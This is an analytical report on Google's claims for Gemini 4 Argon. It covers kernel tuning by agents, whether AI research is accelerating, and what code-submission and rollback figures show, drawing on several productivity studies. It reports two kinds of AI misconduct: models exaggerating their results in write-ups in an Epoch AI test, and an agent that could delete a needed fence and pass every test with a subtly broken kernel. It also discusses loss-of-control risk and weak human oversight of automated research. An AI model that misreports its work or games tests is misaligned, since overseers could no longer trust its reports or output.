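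Batching lets a chip serve several users each time it reads the model's weights. If the chip handles eight conversations together, it reads the weights once and produces eight tokens. The benefit shrinks as the batch grows, because the chip must also read each conversation's stored history and eventually runs out of arithmetic capacity. Requests may also have to wait for a place in a batch.

### Tuning kernels with agents

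Programmers have to keep rewriting kernels. According to CloudRift's *Outperforming vLLM and Llama.cpp on Gemma4-12B*, tuning them can take weeks for one model on one graphics card, and the result doesn't carry over to another model or card. Together AI found that kernels written for one generation of Nvidia chips reached only 42% to 44% of the theoretical limit on the next. This work suits an agent because the agent can time each attempt and check its output against the old kernel's.

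Some possible speedups are risky. Fast kernels load the next data while they calculate with the current data, and instructions called fences make sure the data has arrived. Hazy Research's *ThunderKittens 2.0* (2026) reports that two fences slowed a matrix multiplication kernel by 20 to 30 trillion operations per second, so the developers asked whether the fences were necessary. An agent could delete such a fence, pass every test and leave a kernel that very occasionally reads data too early.

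An agent also needs good measurements. A kernel can request data and carry on working, so timing the request doesn't measure how long the data takes to arrive. Forcing the kernel to wait makes this measurable but disturbs everything that follows. Yao, Guan and colleagues (2026) built a profiler that takes such measurements in separate runs and combines them. When they gave it to Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the average speedup across 44 kernel configurations rose from 5.4% to 8.9%.

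Their second test resembles both of Argon's projects. An agent had to improve a single kernel that runs all of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, to generate text. When the agent had the profiler, its kernel took 1.65 milliseconds per token and was 2.1 times as fast as an optimized setup of PyTorch, a standard AI library. Without the profiler, its kernel took 4.92 milliseconds. PyTorch must have taken about 3.5 milliseconds, so the second kernel was slower than the standard software, which shows that putting a whole model into one kernel doesn't guarantee a gain.

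### The two Argon speedups

Gemma 4 E2B is the smallest model in its family and handles text, images and audio. vLLM's *Google/gemma-4-E2B-it* lists it as having 5 billion weights, though Google describes its effective size as 2 billion. It runs on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. vLLM also supports the family on Google's accelerators and on AMD and Intel chips. It is unclear which hardware Google used, which settings it started from and how many requests it ran at once.

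"End to end" presumably means the whole process from request to finished answer, including vLLM's own work around the model. A 2.85-times speedup would then cut the total time by about 65%, for example from ten seconds to 3.5. This is a stronger claim than the same speedup of one kernel, because it applies to the total time.

Much of that time may have been overhead. At 16 bits each, 2 billion weights take up 4 gigabytes, which a data-center chip with a bandwidth of 3,000 gigabytes per second reads in 1.3 milliseconds. If scheduling in vLLM took another 2 milliseconds between tokens, the chip would be idle most of the time. Another possible cause is a slow kernel for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. FriendliAI's *Benchmark* describes this problem in E4B, a slightly larger Gemma 4 model. E4B mixes two sizes of attention, which forces vLLM to replace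 a fast kernel with a much slower one. If E2B had the same problem, Argon could have gained a lot of speed by fixing it.

The significance of Google's figure depends heavily on the baseline. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 made the larger Gemma model 2.86 times as fast on the DGX Spark, so a standard setting can produce a gain of this size, though the match with Google's figure is probably a coincidence. Argon's result is much more impressive if E2B kept the same weights and gave the same answers.

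The qubits that store information in a quantum computer pick up errors very easily, so the machine repeatedly measures extra qubits for signs of them. AlphaQubit, a decoder based on a neural network, uses these measurements to work out which errors probably occurred. Google's quantum chips can produce a new round of measurements about every microsecond, and a decoder that can't keep up builds a backlog. Starting one kernel can take longer than a microsecond, so when a decoder runs as a chain of small kernels, much of the time is wasted between steps. A single kernel removes these gaps and can keep intermediate results in fast memory.

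With nearly double the throughput, Google needs only about half as many chips to decode the same measurements. Higher throughput doesn't necessarily mean a shorter delay, because a decoder can raise its throughput by collecting measurements into large batches, which makes each measurement wait longer for its result. The longer wait is acceptable when researchers are analyzing stored data, but it is a problem when a quantum computer needs the correction for its next operation. Google's hardware, batch size and delay are unclear, as is the design of the earlier version.

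### From a faster kernel to faster research

Speeding up one part of a system speeds up the whole by less, as Amdahl's law predicts. In *Gemma4 MoE decode GEMV optimization* (2026), a developer called kailashbuki proposed a vLLM kernel for another Gemma 4 model. The kernel was three to five times as fast as the one it replaced, but the time per token improved by at most 46%, and only for small batches. CloudRift's generated kernels were on average 1.3 times as fast as PyTorch's, but the wait for the first token was only 2% to 16% shorter than with standard vLLM. In 2025, AlphaEvolve achieved a 23% speedup in a kernel used to train Gemini, and this shortened the training by 1%.

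One of Argon's two speedups makes a small, finished model run faster, and the other helps quantum computing. Neither affects a central part of AI research. The same skills could matter more for research experiments, which also run on accelerators. If better kernels made every experiment twice as fast, Google would gain as much as if it had doubled its research chips. But engineers have already spent years optimizing the kernels that matter most for training, so improvements that large are much less likely there.

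### Google's two findings

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses Argon's effect on AI research and development (R&D) and concludes that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also finds that some components are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

This assessment concerns the risk that AI could advance faster than people can manage it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its rules for assessing severe risks, warns that a model with strong research abilities could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks in general. For example, if new models appear faster than people can test them, a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. The framework lists misuse, misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) and structural risks as three routes to harm. Google's 2025 wording, quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations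 for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), was narrower and described people misusing a model to speed up AI progress, which could lead to other powerful models being developed or spread unsafely. The Argon report now covers the subject in its chapter on loss of control.

The framework lets Google use its own research progress as evidence, in addition to tests of the model. With weapons or hacking, outsiders might try harder than Google's testers to draw out a model's abilities, but Google doesn't expect any other group to put much more effort than it does into machine learning research. So if Argon could transform this research, Google's staff should be among the first to notice.

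This is a sensible argument, and real research is a better test than a benchmark. But people need time to learn how to use a new model, so its full effect may appear only months later. Google is also judging its own models. If it decided that one had reached a critical level of research ability, it would have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways. That gives Google a reason to be slow to conclude from unclear evidence that a model has reached that level. Its marketing creates the opposite incentive, since Google advertises Argon partly by how much more code its engineers submit.

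A large speedup in some parts of a research project can produce a much smaller speedup overall. In a hypothetical 12-week project, a team spends two weeks choosing and designing experiments, three weeks writing code, five weeks waiting for the experiments to run and two weeks interpreting the results. If agents make the coding five times as fast, the project takes 9.6 weeks, a speedup of 1.25 times. If better kernels also cut the experiments from five weeks to four, it takes 8.6 weeks, a speedup of about 1.4 times. Even if the coding took no time at all, the project would still take nine weeks with the original kernels.

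The team could start a second project while it waits, so its output might rise by more than these figures suggest. But the two projects would have to share the same chips. When code is quick to write and computing power is scarce, research depends more on choosing which ideas to test.

### Epoch AI's test of invention

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. Two of the models hadn't seen the human method. Epoch AI reported on October 7 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. Both models exaggerated their results in their write-ups.

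These scores fit Google's finding that people remain involved. An agent tuning a kernel can test an idea within seconds, but testing a training method is slow and expensive, so a poor choice of direction wastes much more time and money. The exaggerated write-ups are another obstacle, because researchers can't delegate experiments if they have to check every conclusion themselves.

Still, this was a single task with other companies' models. The comparison was also demanding, because Epoch AI chose a method already known to work, while many ideas that human researchers try fail. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the method, so their results are better evidence of an ability to carry out an idea than to invent one. New models will have information about more recent research, so testers will keep needing new unpublished methods.

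### Why acceleration could be closer

Google's two findings are consistent with a major acceleration being either far off or close. Suppose agents do part of the work in almost no time, and people do the rest at their usual speed. Automating half of the work doubles the overall speed, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few steps, so a company can automate many components and see little change until it removes the remaining bottlenecks.

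*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* examines evidence that automated research could bring shrinking doubling times, in which each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the one before because better models do better research. For example, if the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the last, the first two doublings take 21.6 months, compared with 24 at a constant pace. That difference would be hard to notice, but the first ten doublings would take about 54 months instead of 120. An early assessment could therefore correctly find no significant acceleration and still be a poor guide to the next few years.

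People could also remain involved without having much control. The same paper tries to estimate how much research output people would have to supervise, and reviews evidence that supervising it is difficult. If agents produce far more than anyone can read, a person may approve each project while understanding little of it.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a statement warning that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others, backed it. These companies know about unreleased models that outsiders don't, but they also have a commercial interest in making their technology sound powerful. The statement concerns what may happen next, so it doesn't contradict Google's report. Models also change quickly. According to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen,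 2026), Google announced Carbon two weeks after Argon's general release, with improvements in complex software engineering.

The main reason for doubt is limited computing power. The calculation above assumes that agents can speed up every step, but training runs take time even if a model writes the code instantly. If experiments take up 40% of the time and get no faster, automating everything else makes research at most 2.5 times as fast. Agents could raise that limit by writing better kernels or by choosing experiments well enough to need fewer of them. Argon has shown some ability to write better kernels, but Epoch AI's results suggest that models were still weak at choosing experiments in October 2026.

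## More code submissions and fewer rollbacks

Most of Google's launch examples are single projects that the company chose to publish, but it also gave two figures for its engineers' everyday work. Software engineers who used Argon in Antigravity increased their agentic code submissions by more than 35% and reduced code rollbacks by nearly a third, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model*. The claim omits the baseline, the period, the number of engineers and whether they chose to use Argon.

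### What Google may have compared

The engineers must have done the work before Kavukcuoglu announced the general release on 13 October, so the period was probably a few weeks or months. A short period can make rollbacks look rarer than they will turn out to be, because some faults take weeks to appear. If Google compared recent code with code that had been running much longer, the recent code had less time to fail.

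Google may have compared the same engineers before and after they got Argon. If so, the measured difference would also include the effects of everything else that changed in those months, such as improvements to Antigravity or the engineers' growing experience with agents.

Google may instead have compared Argon's users with colleagues who didn't use it, in which case the result depends on who the users were. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose developers chose when to start using AI. Even before they used it, the early adopters were producing nearly two standard deviations more code changes than other developers. If Google's most productive engineers were the first to try Argon, they would have outperformed their colleagues with any model.

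Engineers may also have switched tools. Some Google engineers can use Anthropic's Claude Code, according to AIxploria's *75% of Google's New Code Is Now AI-Generated*. If Google counted only submissions from Antigravity, an engineer who switched to it from Claude Code would have raised the count without doing more work with agents.

### Fewer rollbacks or a lower rate

"Reducing rollbacks by nearly a third" could refer to the number of rollbacks or to the share of submissions that engineers roll back. Suppose engineers made 1,000 agentic submissions before Argon and rolled back 30 of them. With Argon, they make 1,350:

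| | Submissions | Rollbacks | Rollback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Argon | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| With Argon, if the number falls by a third | 1,350 | 20 | 1.5% |
| With Argon, if the rate falls by a third | 1,350 | 27 | 2% |

If the number of rollbacks fell by a third, the rate per code submission halved, but if the rate fell by a third, engineers still dealt with almost as many rollbacks as before.

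The rollback rate can also fall without any improvement in the code. Suppose Argon made no difference to the original 1,000 submissions, and engineers used it to add 350 very simple changes that never caused a fault. They would still roll back 30 submissions, but out of 1,350, so the rate would fall from 3% to 2.2%, a 26% drop that is not far from Google's figure. Adding easy changes can't reduce the number of rollbacks, so a fall in that number would be much stronger evidence that Argon writes better code.

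It is also unclear whether Google counted rollbacks of agentic submissions only or of everything these engineers submitted.

### How much total output rose

The total number of code submissions may have risen by less than 35%, because that figure covers only agentic submissions. Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 submissions were agentic before the rise. If the number of other submissions stayed the same, the total would rise to 2,350, an increase of 17.5%. If each additional agentic submission replaced one that an engineer would have written by hand, the total would stay at 2,000.

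If the number of other submissions is unchanged, total submissions increase by 35% times the share that agents made before Argon. The increase would be 3.5% if that share was a tenth and about 26% if it was three quarters.

Replacement can still be useful, because an engineer who spends ten minutes instructing an agent instead of two hours writing code has time for other work, such as design. Neither of Google's figures would measure this benefit.

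### The share of Google's code that AI writes

Google doesn't appear to have published the agentic share of its submissions, but it has often given the share of its new code that AI generates. AIxploria reports that this share rose from 25% to 75% in 18 months, reaching 75% by April 2026. *Google's Gemini Code Assist*, a skeptical review of Google's evidence for its coding tools, reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai put it at 30% on an earnings call on 24 April 2025.

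These figures may cover different kinds of work. A line counts as AI-generated whether a tool completed it as a programmer typed or an agent wrote the whole change, so AI's share of code can be much larger than agents' share of submissions.

Productivity can rise by less than the share of code that AI generates. When that share was 30%, Google estimated that AI had raised engineering velocity by 10%, measured as additional engineering capacity in hours per week, or four hours for someone who works 40. Much of the generated code presumably replaced typing, and engineers also have to decide what to build, read existing code and find faults.

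The rapid growth before Argon makes a before-and-after comparison hard to interpret. A share that triples in 18 months grows by about 6.3% a month on average, which adds up to 35% in about five months. Google announced Argon about five months after the 75% figure. The share couldn't have kept growing that fast, since it would have passed 100%, but the number of agentic submissions could have. If Google used the spring of 2026 as its baseline, its engineers might have achieved much of the 35% increase with an older model.

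But if agents already made 75% of submissions, taking over all the rest would increase their submissions by only a third, which is less than Google's figure. Total submissions would also have to rise at least slightly.

### What the two counts miss

A one-line correction and a new feature each count as one submission. Edits by Google's earlier ECO system averaged about four lines, while Argon's 11-hour run on ADK produced a single pull request with six proposals, two of which shipped. Counting submissions would make ECO look far more productive than Argon, regardless of how valuable the changes were.

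The submission count also leaves out failed attempts. If an engineer spends an afternoon trying to get Argon to fix a bug and then gives up, the lost time doesn't lower the count. Engineers may also split their work into smaller pieces if they know managers are counting. AIxploria mentions Google has AI adoption goals, which could encourage this.

Someone also has to review the additional code. If each review takes 20 minutes, 350 more submissions take reviewers about 117 hours. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes how a team in Google Cloud's Office of the CTO found that agents had moved its bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

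Rollback counts mainly reflect faults that appear quickly and have an obvious cause. If a change makes a program use slightly more memory each day, engineers may notice only after weeks, when other code already depends on the change. They will then usually write a correction instead of rolling back the original.

Code can work perfectly and still make later work harder. If an agent copies a function into five files instead of sharing one version, nothing fails, but the next engineer who corrects the function has to find all five copies. He et al. cite studies in which AI-generated code added this kind of burden, and a controlled experiment that found no added burden when other developers later extended code written with AI. The evidence on maintenance is mixed, and a low rollback rate doesn't show that code will be easy to maintain.

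### A company that doubled its pull requests

He and colleagues give the most detailed account of what can underlie figures like Google's. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company had no say in the analysis.

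Developers active in early 2025 averaged 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. That increase also reflects everything else that changed at the company, so the researchers also compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. They used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to estimate what would have happened anyway.

For example, suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while colleagues whose AI use stays the same go from 20 to 22. The developer's output grows by a factor of 1.5 and the colleagues' by a factor of 1.1, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5/1.1, or about 1.36.

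The researchers' main estimate with this method was 1.46 times. The rest of the doubling reached all developers at about the same time in early 2026. Better models and automated code review may have caused part of it, so the researchers put AI's full effect between about 1.5 and 2.09 times. Two other statistical methods, which compared adopters only with people who hadn't adopted yet, gave an average effect of 14% to 18%, and neither result was clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

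A simple before-and-after comparison at this company showed a 109% increase, while an analysis with better controls showed 46%. If Google's 35% also comes from a simple comparison, Argon's own contribution could be much smaller.

Practice seems to have mattered a lot. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing with accumulated use. Heavy users reached about three times their earlier output, while light users gained nothing, although some developers may have used AI heavily because they were already productive. The researchers found no clear sign that AI users pulled further ahead of other developers after each of three major model releases. That test was weak because few developers still worked without AI by then, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a new model alone quickly raised Google's submissions by a third.

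AI adoption also raised output more in newer code, by 44% in repositories created since 2022 compared with 12% in older ones. The 12% gain could have been chance. Google has a lot of old code, so its engineers may find large gains harder to achieve.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the company's developers didn't simply split their work into smaller pull requests to meet the target. The additional pull requests included more features and bug fixes than routine maintenance. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

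Reverts (pull requests that undo earlier ones) rose to 1.4 times their earlier level per developer, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times theirs. The share of pull requests that were reverts therefore fell, so the company could accurately have reported either 40% more reverts per developer or a lower revert rate.

Code review changed much more:

| | Before or early in the rollout | By the end |
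|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer handled about twice as many as before. The steady revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that the code was equally good, because people were reading less of it and would only revert faults that someone found. If Google's engineers also relied more on automated review during the Argon period, its rollback figure would have the same weakness.

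Average spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The cost of Argon's additional submissions is unclear.

He and colleagues also describe a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who made about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most, close to Google's 35%. But engineers probably use AI more and make more pull requests in weeks when they have a lot of code to write, so AI may not have caused all of the difference.

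### From written code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effect of AI beyond the pull request. They combined public records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with someone who was similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier. Using the earlier year reduced the risk that the comparison group was already using AI privately.

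The researchers estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic completion of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. Each measure in the table is closer to finished software than the one above it:

| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
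| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to bottlenecks. People still have to review code, combine it with other work and decide when to release it, so a large increase in new code creates a backlog.

They measure how strong these bottlenecks are with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for bicycle frames and pairs of wheels, because more frames don't help if there are no more wheels. Their estimate for AI output and human effort is 0.25, which is close to that extreme. For a single stage of production, with equal weight on both inputs, this gives

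Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code coming from the previous stage, H is the human effort applied to it, and Y is the output. All three start at 1, and the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If AI doubles A while H stays the same, Y rises to 1.21. If A grows without limit, Y only approaches 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption for this example, but whatever the weights, output has a ceiling unless people's later work also speeds up.

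Google's submissions are most similar to pull requests, which rose by 150% in this study while releases rose by 30%, a fifth as much. If the same ratio held at Google, its 35% increase in submissions would lead to about 7% more releases. This is only a rough estimate, because many companies release on a fixed schedule and may put more changes into each release, which a count of releases doesn't measure.

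Demirer and colleagues also studied new apps on the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a software download site. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four. The additional apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. Neither explanation applies directly to Google's engineers, who mostly work on products that already have users, and the study doesn't cover companies' internal software.

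### Controlled trials

A randomized trial assigns AI use to people or tasks by chance, so differences in skill and motivation tend to even out. He and colleagues cite earlier trials in which developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. Results can differ for work on a large, familiar codebase.

METR, a research organization that studies AI capabilities, tested this in early 2025. Its trial covered 246 tasks in mature projects, done by 16 developers who had worked on those projects for an average of five years, according to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly assigned whether a developer could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of effects consistent with the data) from 2% to 39% longer.

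METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results that February:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new ones | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both results are consistent with no effect, but METR considers them unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that took two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

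It also had trouble measuring time, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running and couldn't easily say how long the first task had taken. The same thing happens when engineers use Argon, so for that kind of work, counting finished changes has an advantage over timing tasks.

Agents have improved greatly since these trials, so the early slowdown isn't a good guide to Argon, but the trials are useful for planning a test of it. Google could avoid much of METR's recruitment problem, because an employer can decide who gets a new tool first. It could give the next model to a random half of its teams for three months and count all submissions, rollbacks and hours of review in both halves. That would produce a much better estimate than the one it published for Argon.

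### Doubts among Google's employees

Bloomberg reported on 30 September, the day Google announced Argon, that some Google employees had found the model performed worse on real work than its benchmark scores suggested. Schoon (2026) summarized the article the next day in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* and noted that Google defended the model's performance. It is unclear how many employees had doubts or which tasks they had tried.

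Their experience is compatible with the figures Google published two weeks later. An agent can raise the number of submissions by handling many routine changes well and still fail on the hard problems that experienced engineers care about most. Personal impressions can also be wrong in either direction. METR found in its first trial that developers' own estimates of how much AI sped them up could be quite unreliable, and an engineer may remember one infuriating failure better than 20 easy successes.

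An outside benchmark gives the employees some support. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether a model's code is good enough for the people who maintain a project to accept. Experienced open-source maintainers wrote the grading criteria, which cover design and thoroughness as well as correctness, and a solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Compared with the previous version, 1.1, the model solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. Cognition published scores for both:

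| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

Argon trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by about seven points on the older version and 19 points on the newer one. Three other models lost a similar share of their scores, so the problem isn't specific to Argon. But Google also advertised Argon as first on the Vals Index, which combines finance, coding, law and tax tests. An engineer who expected the best available model for large code changes could reasonably have been disappointed.

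Cognition sells its own coding agent, Devin, which competes with Antigravity, so it has an interest in showing that other companies' models fall short. The benchmark also doesn't reproduce how Google's engineers work. They can correct Argon as it works, give it their team's guidelines and choose tasks that suit it, which would help it produce more acceptable code than in Cognition's test.
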